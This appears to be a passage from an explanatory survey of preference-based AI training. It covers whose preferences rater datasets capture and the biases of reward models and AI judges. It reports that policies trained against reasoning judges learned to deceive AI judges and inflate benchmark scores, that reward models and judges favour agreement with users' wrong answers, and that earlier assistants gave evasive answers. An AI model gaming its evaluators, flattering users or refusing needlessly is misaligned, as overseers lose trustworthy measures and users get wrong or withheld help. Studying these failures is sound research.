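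The construction depends on a mismatch between the outputs that raters compared and those that the policy produces. The developers of Rufus-Air, who trained against an existing reward model, could easily have had such a mismatch. The researchers do not establish how badly RLHF can perform without one. Their results also describe worst cases, so typical losses may be far smaller.

### Whose preferences developers collect

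The early evidence came from opinion polls. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs to 1,498 US survey questions with those of 60 demographic groups. A score of 1 means that the probability a model gives each answer exactly matches the share of the group that chose it. OpenAI's davinci, trained only on internet text, scored 0.772 for very conservative respondents and 0.768 for very liberal ones. OpenAI tuned text-davinci-003 with human feedback, and it scored 0.661 and 0.711 for the same two groups.

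The tuned model thus moved away from both groups, moving further from conservatives. It tended to put nearly all its probability on one answer, such as more than 99% on approving of Joe Biden, and few groups are that uniform. Strong optimisation against a single pooled score could produce this pattern. The models may have differed in other ways, and they are now several generations old.

Newer datasets make it possible to look at the raters themselves. This table compares HH-RLHF with three of them.

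| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment | PLURAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 | about 500,000 |
| People | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 | 2,000 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% | 0% |
| Source of the preferences | Raters' choices | Raters' scores | Raters' choices | Survey answers, converted by language models |

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and scored the replies. Many conversations were deliberately about values or controversial subjects. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and llama-7b ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Some of this variation is noise, since even samples of 100 people produced quite different winners. In the US sample, even the most popular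 model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when it appeared alongside three others.

PRISM's participants all spoke English, and more than 40% came from the United States or Britain. Community Alignment covers the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Its designers, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), report in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that they first surveyed 15,000 people in those countries, asking them to choose among replies written to express different values. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the 21 models they tested almost always leaned secular and individualist when answering in English, a problem that wider recruitment can't solve. The models' range covered only 41% of the participants' preference scores.

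So raters seldom get the chance to choose anything else. A set of four ordinary samples from a model included a reply with traditional values only 15% of the time. When the researchers asked a model to write four replies that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. They then fine-tuned models towards particular values. Models trained on ordinary samples beat the originals little more often than chance, even when the samples were PRISM's replies from 21 models. Models trained on the varied sets won about 70% to 90% of the time. An AI judge both labelled the training pairs and scored the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn the judge's distinctions, but it is weaker evidence of whether people would be happier with the outcome.

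In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) recruited no raters. They took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in a large international values survey and had language models turn each person's answers into a prompt with a preferred and a rejected reply. A simple classifier choosing among five countries identified a respondent's country 89% of the time from the original answers and 78% of the time from the synthetic pairs. The pairs therefore keep most of the national signal, but the language models may also have added stereotypes of how, for instance, a Brazilian would put things.

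### Better samples and separate models

A representative sample changes how much each group counts, but preferences are still combined by Borda count. If 80% of a college chatbot's users have high incomes, a perfectly representative sample still produces the wrong decision about the Pell Grant. Kirk and colleagues found something similar when they simulated small groups choosing a model for the whole US sample. Groups of 100 white participants tended to choose models that were at least as good for the population on average as those chosen by 100 representative participants, but non-white participants were worse off.

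Developers can also keep the disagreement visible. In *distributional preference learning*, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to output a range of scores for each reply, for example a mean μ and a standard deviation s. The chance that A beats B becomes

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Without being told that HH-RLHF mixes two sets of instructions, one such model attributed 47% of the variation in scores to hidden context in the combined data, compared with 11% in the helpfulness data alone. Scoring each reply by the bottom 1% of its range reduced the preference for jailbroken replies from 25.1% with an ordinary reward model to 13.4% with the better of two variants. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

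That caution is useful when one of the hidden criteria is safety. It would be harmful in the Pell Grant case, because most users dislike the information and a pessimistic score reflects their view. The method also doesn't reveal which users hold which preference.

If a system knows something about the user, it can give different answers to different people. Agarwal and colleagues used DPO to train separate models for five countries and reduced the error against independent measures of national culture by up to 27.7% relative to their baselines. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the replies more typical of their country's values, but they were not asked which reply they would want. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains country-specific reward models on PRISM, which has enough pairs for only seven countries.

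Data becomes scarce when raters are split into smaller groups. Brodkey and Tamez (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, note that training separately for every combination of K overlapping groups can create up to 2^K learning problems, or 1,024 for ten groups. They look for a way to protect every group without splitting the data this way. A reward model for one person has even less data, since the median participant supplied 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment.

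*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow an individual user's criteria, using pairs of replies in which one satisfies that user's rubric and the other violates it. Scores on it correlate more strongly with results from best-of-N and PPO than scores on earlier benchmarks do. But a more accurate model of someone's preferences isn't always good for them. A person who rates flattery highly would get a reward model that rewards it. Santurkar and colleagues warn of echo chambers and polarisation, and Kirk and colleagues note that people may want things that harm themselves or others.

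### Choosing the rule on purpose

A developer can replace the Borda count with another voting rule. *Nash learning from human feedback* treats training as a game between two policies, each rewarded for producing output that raters prefer to the other's. At equilibrium, neither policy can gain by changing only its own strategy. In the opening example, both would always produce A. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the lowest possible distortion, D, with or without a KL constraint.

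It also gives 40% of raters their last choice every time. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that when preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, no output wins outright and the policy has to randomise. Users who ask the same question would then get different answers for no reason they could see. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes instead to represent groups in proportion to their size, so the policy in the example would produce A about 60% of the time and B about 40%. That seems fair for matters of taste, but less attractive if the 40% are mistaken about a fact.

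Voting theory also assumes that the candidates are fixed. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports the objection that language models can produce a vast number of outputs and keep changing as developers collect data. Raters may also vote strategically. If the 60% in the example falsely ranked B last, B's average win rate would fall to 0.4 and A would win even under the Borda count. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but people voting in public might.

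Developers can also write down what they want and train the model to follow it. People can then read the document and object to it. But the problem of pooling remains because, as Halpern and colleagues note, someone still has to choose the principles and decide which takes priority when they conflict. Anthropic's 2022 constitution was a list of principles that its models used to judge and revise their own outputs. It drew on sources, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, that *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes as Western liberal-democratic.

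PRISM gives some idea of where people would object to a written specification. Participants rated the importance of various qualities in an AI system from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with fairly little spread, while reflecting the participant's values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. A developer could probably write rules about accuracy that most people would accept, but participants disagreed even about whether it mattered that a system reflect their values.

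## Fitting a reward model: what it copies and what it adds

Pooling affects which preferences a reward model is trained on. The fitted model can score any output, including kinds that no rater has judged, and its scores can reflect preferences that the raters never had.

### Many scores fit the same comparisons

The comparisons determine only part of the score. They leave open a constant for each prompt, which does no harm because it doesn't change the best policy. Gaps in the data are a bigger problem. Suppose that in every recorded pair the better reply is also the longer one, and raters choose it 73% of the time. Write q for the difference in quality and ℓ for the difference in length, both equal to 1 in these pairs, and let the score difference be

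$$r_A - r_B = a\,q + b\,\ell$$

Any a and b that add up to 1 predict 73% and so have the same loss. Their predictions differ on a new pair in which the better reply is the shorter one, because the score difference is then a − b. The reward model gives the better reply a 73% chance of winning if a = 1 and b = 0, but only 27% if a = 0 and b = 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that the comparisons leave the reward underdetermined outside the coverage of the data.

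In real data the better reply is sometimes shorter, so the comparisons contain some evidence about a and b. But length is easy for a model to detect, while judging correctness may require solving the problem. Neural networks trained by gradient descent also tend to learn simple patterns first, according to research cited in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026).

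In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) measured how much one reward model relied on such surface features. They trained it from Google's Gemma 2 9B on a public preference dataset, Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, and tested it on RM-Bench. This benchmark includes each good and bad reply in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. When both replies had the same style, the model scored the better one higher 70.6% of the time. The figure was 87.6% when the better reply had the more elaborate style and 42.4%, below chance, when the worse reply did.

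The researchers then retrained the model on the same pairs, weighting some more heavily to make it depend less on style. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% where style pointed to the wrong reply, and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where style pointed to the right one. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 66.9% to 66.4%, so a developer who checked only that figure would have had little reason to choose one model over the other.

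### From a slight imbalance to a strong preference for length

Length is the classic example. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2024) studied open datasets in which the longer reply was preferred 56% to 63% of the time. If replies differed only in length, those rates would give reward gaps of 0.24 to 0.53. Wang and colleagues, who cite these figures, say that reward models fitted to such data amplify the mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and score.

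This can happen even if raters don't care about length. Suppose one reply in each pair is correct, raters always choose it, and it happens to be the longer one 60% of the time. The reward model is poor at judging correctness. Its guess is right in only 55% of pairs, whichever reply is longer. The best-fitting score difference is then

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.55}{0.45}\,s + \ln\frac{0.60}{0.40}\,\ell \approx 0.20\,s + 0.41\,\ell$$

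where s is 1 if the model's guess favours A and −1 if it favours B, and ℓ is 1 if A is longer and −1 if B is. Length has the larger coefficient, so the longer reply gets the higher score in every single pair. The raters chose it 60% of the time, and purely because it was correct.

The fitting has worked correctly here. The model is right in 60% of pairs when it goes by length, compared with 55% if it used its own guess, and its predicted probabilities are accurate on average. Problems arise when a developer uses the scores to rank replies, or optimises strongly against them. Length would be less useful to a model that judged correctness better. If the model's guess were right 95% of the time, the coefficient on s would be 2.94, and the guess would always outweigh length.

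### Biases in five reward models

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models: an older one built on the language model DeBERTa, one from the research institute AllenAI built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The Skywork models share a training pipeline but start from different language models, one from the Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family.

To test for length bias, the researchers used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. For each problem they collected a wrong solution (184 words on average), a correct one of similar length (171 words) and a padded rewrite of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct one is padded. The table also includes results for tests of hedging and agreement with the user.

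| | DeBERTa | AllenAI-Llama-8B | Skywork-Llama-8B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers concise correct solution to wrong one | 49.5% | 81.2% | 75.2% | 84.9% | 79.3% |
| Prefers padded correct solution to wrong one | 83.7% | 56.2% | 67.7% | 71.0% | 67.5% |
| Fall in accuracy when the correct answer is hedged (points) | 9.4 | 22.6 | 27.1 | 23.1 | 30.6 |
| Agrees with a user's wrong answer | 63.3% | 58.3% | 30.8% | 23.7% | 43.1% |

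DeBERTa behaves much like the model in the example above. It can't distinguish a correct solution from a wrong one of similar length, so its 83.7% on the padded versions comes from the padding. Padding instead lowers the accuracy of the four newer models by 7.5 to 25 points, which means they often score a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the developers of the newer models had curated their data to remove the preference for length. The Skywork team had selected 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million. Wang and colleagues report that the Skywork models are among the most robust to length and formatting on RM-Bench, so a model can evidently pass one test of length bias and fail another.

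On RewardBench 2, a broad benchmark, the newer models still tended to score longer replies higher, so they don't dislike length in general. Their rank correlations between score and length were between 0.27 and 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. This isn't necessarily bias, because the longer replies there may be better. In the maths test, marking padding down is reasonable in itself, and some of the rewrites may contain new mistakes because an 8-billion-parameter model wrote them. Such mistakes could account for part of the fall, but neither point fully justifies a preference for the wrong solution.

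### Hedging, agreement and answer order

To test hedging, Fein and colleagues put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" before an otherwise identical answer. A direct correct answer should score highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. Across four sets of questions, hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. On maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred a hedged correct answer to a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

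In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the models also scored the direct wrong answer above the hedged wrong one more than half the time. The exception was AllenAI's model on a set of questions with plausible distractors. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiments also overlooked more errors in assertive text, so the models' bias may well come from the raters. But Fein and colleagues did not ask people to judge the same pairs, so it isn't clear whether the models penalize hedging more than people do.

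The agreement test covered only questions for which a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the prompt contained no suggestion from the user. The researchers then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt and counted how often the model preferred the reply that repeated it. The rates range from 24% to 63%. Ignorance of the correct answer is therefore not a good explanation for these errors.

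Answer order is a less familiar source of bias. Fein and colleagues listed the possible answers in the question and moved the correct one from first to last place, which should make no difference to its score. In maths, this changed Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy by 24.3 points and Skywork-Qwen-8B's by 7.5. On BigBench, a collection of varied tasks, the changes were 0.0 and 9.5 points. The newer models generally favoured the first option and DeBERTa the last. Reward models rarely train on questions of this kind, so their raters' comparisons can contain little information about where in a list the right answer should be. The bias probably comes from the part of the score that those comparisons don't determine.

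### What the reward model inherits from pretraining

A reward model usually starts out as a language model and keeps what that model learned from its training text, except where fitting it to the comparisons requires a change. Where the comparisons contain little evidence, this earlier learning can determine the score.

Christian and colleagues looked for such traces in ten open reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. They gave each model 54 variations of questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked possible answers by score. To classify the answers, they used a dictionary from psychology that separates *agency* (individual goals such as freedom and success) from *communion* (relationships such as love and family).

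Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. When the question was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed, as expected if the models were responding to the meaning of the words. The differences were medium-sized (standardised effect of 0.40 to 0.43). Both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers, with averages of five and zero for the Gemma-based models and 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama-based models.

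Model size might explain some of this difference, because three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. The researchers therefore compared the language models themselves, using the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to the same words. They found the same split in both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions that had only been pretrained.

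They also used the result behind DPO, in which the reward is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between two policies' probabilities. Any two language models can be read this way, as if someone had trained one into the other, and the ratio shows what reward would have been needed. Very unlikely words distort the raw ratio, so the researchers weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

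$$\frac{p+q}{2}\,(\ln q - \ln p)$$

Here p is the word's probability under Gemma and q is its probability under Llama. For the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" ranked first in the whole shared vocabulary and "Love" second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

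### Whether more comparisons wash it out

To see whether preference training removes the gap, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma and Llama with the same comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap narrowed over the first 4,000 of about 9,600 training steps, then stayed roughly constant. In separate runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data reduced the gap, and it took about 100,000 pairs to largely remove it.

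The gap was more persistent for reward models built on Qwen, which favoured communion even more than Gemma's did and still differed from both other families after training on more than 100,000 pairs. The researchers also found a large gap between two published reward models trained on over 630,000 pairs, but their developers had used a method designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text, which could also preserve its leanings.

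Ranking freedom above love is neither right nor wrong, so these leanings are not biases in the same sense as preferring a wrong maths solution. But if two reward models learned from the same comparisons and still disagree, they can't both match the raters' preferences. The evidence is mostly about one-word answers, and the comparisons probably contained few of those. A leaning found in one-word answers might matter less in a long reply about tax law, where the comparisons provide more evidence of what raters prefer.

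### What reward models memorise

Language models also leave traces in the replies that raters compare. Fein and colleagues measured how much probability each of ten language models assigned to 4,800 replies, relative to the other nine models, and correlated this with the five reward models' scores. The average absolute correlation was only about 0.1. However, all five tended to give higher scores to replies to which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct assigned relatively high probability. These correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.37, the highest of which corresponds to about 14% of the variance in ranks.

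This test can't rule out that text in that style is also better. The Llama-based reward models favoured it too, so the pattern can't be explained only by models favouring text from related models.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied how such associations form in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*. They trained reward models from a 1-billion-parameter Llama on 25 overlapping subsets of PRISM and did the same for the English part of Community Alignment. Each rater's comparisons were in 20 of each dataset's 25 subsets. For every pair, the researchers calculated how much higher the average probability of the rater's choice was among models trained on that pair than among models that were not. A large difference means the models had to memorise the pair because they could not predict the rater's choice from the other data.

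In PRISM, which has replies from 21 language models, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which models had written the two replies. The reward models were not given the language models' names, but they seem to have distinguished them by style. They ranked the 21 much as the raters did, with a rank correlation above 0.8. On unseen pairs, they predicted the raters' choices well when a popular model's reply won, but badly when an unpopular model's reply won. When pairs of the latter kind were in the training data, the reward models learned them as exceptions.

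A reward model can therefore often guess which reply people preferred by recognising which model wrote it. This improves its accuracy on any test that uses the same models, but doesn't help when both replies come from one model, as they do in reinforcement learning. A policy could then gain reward by sounding more like a popular model without becoming more useful.

The reward models also relied too heavily on length and compliance. They generalised easily to pairs in which the winner was longer or did what the user asked, but had to memorise pairs in which the winner was a refusal or a brief reply, sometimes just a single word.

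In Community Alignment, the models did poorly on unseen comparisons from one group of raters, the roughly 14% with no more than a secondary education. Nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment meant to reach less educated people. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these raters' English or topics, and conclude that the models had memorised an artefact of how the dataset was assembled.

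Recruitment wave and education overlap almost completely, so the analysis can't separate their effects. These raters may simply have different preferences, which would be the reason for recruiting them. If so, the reward models learned a general pattern from the majority's preferences but memorized the minority's as individual exceptions, which are of little use on new prompts.

In both datasets, wins for replies that accept the user's framing without question were harder for reward models to predict. If fitting turned raters' approval of users who are right into approval of all users, these wins should have been easy to predict. Other signs of sycophancy had little effect on either training or test performance. This evidence is modest, because automated labels for framing are imprecise and Community Alignment in particular shows little preference for agreement to begin with.

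These experiments probably overstate how much memorising happens in practice, because the researchers trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on unseen pairs was best after one, at 65% for PRISM and 72% for Community Alignment. A smaller check with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results. The researchers also report that the models memorised the pairs with the clearest winners most, when close calls would have been a better use of capacity. In PRISM, this may partly result from the training objective, which took account of how strongly raters preferred the winner.

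### Raters, fitting or pretraining

To find the source of a bias, researchers have to vary one possible source and hold the others fixed. The agency and communion experiments did this for pretraining, using identical comparisons and settings. The Skywork models allow a rougher test. Skywork-Llama-8B and Skywork-Qwen-8B had the same pipeline and similar sizes, but padding lowered accuracy by 7.5 points for the Llama model and 13.9 for the Qwen model. The starting language model evidently affects ordinary biases as well as values.

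Fitting contributes the difference between raters' choices and the reward model's choices on the same new pairs. Stiennon and colleagues' edited summaries are still among the cleaner examples, because both people and the reward model judged them. None of the newer studies measures how much each of the three sources contributes to a single bias.

Raters' choices have a mild imbalance in length, and fitting the reward model makes it stronger. The bias reverses in the newer models, which suggests that its direction depends more on the choice of data than on the starting model. The penalty for hedging probably begins with raters, but its size in people is unknown. The bias for answer order probably doesn't come from raters, and the agency and communion leanings clearly come from pretraining.

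The source of a bias also determines whether more comparisons would help. They wouldn't reduce a taste that the raters share. They can reduce biases inherited from pretraining, although 100,000 pairs were not enough for Qwen. For biases from fitting, the kind of comparison matters more than the number. In the example at the start of this section, a million more pairs in which the better reply is also longer would leave a and b as uncertain as before, but pairs in which the better reply is shorter would begin to separate them.

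## Using AI judges and written rubrics as evaluators

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and developers need new ones whenever they change what they want from a model. A language model can do the same labelling much more cheaply. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another.

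Besides reducing cost, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted a training objective that people could read, which nobody can do with tens of thousands of individual labels. They also wanted a less evasive assistant. Crowdworkers at Anthropic had rewarded evasive answers to sensitive questions, and the company's earlier assistant had learned to give them.

### Comparisons guided by written principles

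Constitutional AI starts with a model trained only to be helpful. The model answers a prompt designed to draw out harmful content, criticises its answer using one of 16 written principles, and rewrites it. The researchers repeated the critique and revision four times for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing a principle at random each time, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions.

AI labels then replaced the raters' judgements of harm. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a second language model received them as options in a multiple-choice question, with a principle for choosing between them, such as which answer "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers used the probabilities that this second model gave to options A and B as the label, so a pair might be recorded as 0.7 for A instead of a simple win. They combined 182,831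 of these comparisons with 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness, which human raters still judged, then fitted one reward model to both sets and trained the policy against it.

The Bradley-Terry loss for a label of p is lowest when the two responses' scores differ by ln(p/(1 − p)), whether p comes from a model's probability or a split among raters. For a label of 0.99, that difference is 4.6 points. When the researchers let the labelling model reason in writing first, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1, and the trained policies gave more extreme answers. Restricting labels to between 0.4 and 0.6, which caps the target difference at 0.405, gave better results.

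Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human labels for harm. But the test favoured the new method, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, while the raters who produced the older human labels were not. Models trained for too long on the AI labels became overly harsh or added stock reassurances, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most answers to hostile prompts.

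In later tests reviewed in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), people showed no significant preference between models trained on AI feedback and models trained on human feedback for summaries and helpful dialogue. They rated the models trained on AI feedback higher on harmlessness.

### Scoring directly, with or without reasoning

A developer can also skip the reward model and prompt a language model for a score, as an early version of *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) did. The judge typically rates each output from 1 to 10, and the rating becomes the reward. Whole-number ratings produce many ties, so *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. If a judge gives a probability of 0.6 to a score of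 7 and 0.4 to 8, the reward is 7.4.

They also tried a judge that compares outputs in pairs, and rewarded each output by its share of wins against the rest of its group. This is the Borda count again, with the AI judge's choices as the votes. Training with this judge took about six times as long, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size.

They mainly asked whether a judge should reason before it scores. They treated OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the standard and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning in a style learned from gpt-oss-120b. On a fixed test set, the two kinds performed about equally well. Agreement with the standard, corrected for chance, was 0.88 for a 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason and 0.89 for an 8-billion-parameter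 judge that did.

Policies trained with the non-reasoning judges eventually got almost full marks from those judges, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Policies trained with the reasoning judges scored well with both their own judges and gpt-oss-120b, but they had learned to deceive AI judges. One of them, built on a small Llama model, outscored several leading systems on a public benchmark that used a different judge.

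Agreement on a fixed test set is evidently a poor predictor of how reliable a judge will remain during training. A high score from a second AI judge is also weak evidence of quality, because the same tricks may work on both judges.

### Rubrics as rewards

For a maths problem with a known answer, or code with a set of tests, developers can reward correctness directly. Rubrics extend this approach to questions without a single right answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 yes-or-no criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and science prompts, working from a reference answer. If c_j is 1 when an output meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and w_j is the criterion's weight, the reward is

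$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The policy generated 16 answers to each prompt, GPT-4o-mini graded them, and GRPO updated the policy to make answers with higher rewards more likely. In another version, the judge used the whole rubric to give each answer a single score from 1 to 10.

Rubrics written from a reference answer did best in an experiment that trained policies on prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested them on 1,000 others. A policy trained on direct scores reached 23.9%. Giving the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and giving it a rubric written without a reference answer raised it to 32.0%. With a rubric written from the reference answer, the policy reached 35.9%, slightly above the 34.8% reached with the physicians' own rubrics.

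In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the final answers, so some of the gain on HealthBench may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is better evidence because the correct answers are known. It was up to 7% relative to direct scoring, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

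According to *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), this had become a standard way to train models on open-ended tasks by 2026. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that uses rubrics for open-ended questions and automatic checks for the rest, and reports that combining the two worked better than using either alone.

### Length, cited authority and confident tone

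Many AI judges, like human raters, are swayed by surface features. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built JudgeBiasBench to measure this. They started with pairs of answers in which people had chosen the better one. For most of the 12 biases they tested, a language model rewrote the pair so that the worse answer gained a feature and the better one lost it, while changing the substance as little as possible. The bias rate is the share of a judge's originally correct choices that become wrong.

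*Length bias* means preferring a longer answer that is no better. *Authority bias* means preferring an answer because it cites a source, whether or not the source is any good, as in "According to the Principles of Numeric Hierarchy (Vol. 4), 0.11 is greater than 0.9." *Assertiveness bias* means preferring confident wording, illustrated by the same false claim beginning with "Undoubtedly". The table gives bias rates for six AI judges and one reward model, and includes a test of answer position.

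| | Accuracy on original pairs | Length | Cited authority | Confident tone | First position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1% | 66.0% | 28.2% | 35.3% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 41.2% | 12.9% | 17.7% | 45.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 80.4% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 9.0% | 25.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4% | 22.5% | 10.6% | 11.6% | 7.9% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 30.5% | 5.6% | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 11.2% | 3.1% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
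| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-8B | 83.0% | 15.5% | 3.6% | 6.3% | – |

More accurate judges tend to be less biased, but o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are equally accurate, and one has almost three times the length bias of the other. The judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

Some of these reversals are noise. Across all 12 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 right choices to wrong ones and 291 wrong choices to right ones, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 69.1% to 47.6%, a drop too large to be noise.

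The way the rewritten pairs were filtered also pushes the rates down. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check the pairs and discarded any in which it no longer chose the originally better answer. This removed pairs where the rewriting had changed which answer was better, but also pairs where the added feature misled Gemini and might have misled other strong judges too.

Results depend heavily on how the test is built. The Skywork reward model in the table changes 6.3% of its correct choices when the tone changes. What appears to be the same model lost 27.1 points of accuracy in Fein and colleagues' hedging test.

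### Position

*Position bias* is a judge's preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Swapping the two answers and asking the judge again tests for this bias. Reward models have a related sensitivity to the order of options within a question.

Suppose a judge picks the first answer in 60 of 100 pairs. This isn't yet evidence of bias, since the better answer may have come first in 60 of them. After a swap, a judge that went only by content would pick the first answer in 40. If it picks the first answer in 60 again, position must be affecting its choices. Let f be the number of pairs in which it picks the first position both times, and s the number in which it picks the second position both times. The remaining pairs each contribute one first-position choice to the total of 120, so

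$$(100 - f - s) + 2f = 120 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f - s = 20$$

Position therefore decided at least 20 of the pairs. In the simplest case, f is 20 and s is 0. Averaging the two orders then removes the advantage of coming first by turning those 20 pairs into ties, with one win for each answer. The other 80 results don't change.

But the 20 ties don't show which answer is better. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that position bias is strongest when answers are similar in quality, so the ties are probably the closest pairs. Averaging also doesn't remove any bias that stays with an answer when its position changes. If the judge chose a worse answer in 15 of the 80 consistent pairs because it was longer, it is still wrong in all 15.

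Averaging probabilities can also weaken a real preference. Say the judge's content-based preference for an answer is one point in log-odds, and appearing first adds two points while appearing second subtracts two. The judge chooses that answer with probability σ(1 + 2) = 0.95 when it comes first and σ(1 − 2) = 0.27 when it comes second. The average is 0.61, which corresponds to a preference of 0.45 points instead of one. Averaging the log-odds would recover the full point only if the position effect is the same size for every pair.

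Recent judges still fail the swap test often. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares responses that contain advertising, eight judges gave inconsistent results after a swap 31.4% of the time on average, and the most consistent judge did so 24.4% of the time. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the rate ranged from 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. These figures include noise, since a judge that chose at random would be inconsistent half the time.

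If a judge's inconsistent choices mostly favour one position, they show bias rather than noise. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was inconsistent on 908 pairs of summaries. In 794 of them it picked the second position both times, and in one it picked the first position both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was inconsistent on only 142 pairs and leaned much less towards either position. JudgeBiasBench would miss a bias towards the second position, because it starts with the better answer in first place and counts the correct choices lost when that answer moves to second.

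Judging one answer at a time avoids this problem, but *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) finds that the order of the score options, or of the criteria in a rubric, can still affect a judge's scores.

### A judge's preference for its own outputs

*Self-preference* means that a model rates its own outputs more favourably than their quality warrants. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, linked it to the model's ability to recognise its own text. Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's outputs may really be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses the same difficulty for *family preference*, or favouritism towards related models.

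Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer contains commas or whether code passes a test. They counted how often each of 12 judges wrongly passed an output, using only criteria the output had failed. They then divided each judge's rate for its own outputs by its rate for unrelated models' outputs, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

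On coding problems, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for gpt-oss-120b, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 1 for Gemma 3 27B. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, most ratios were between 1 and 1.5, and only two were clearly above 1.
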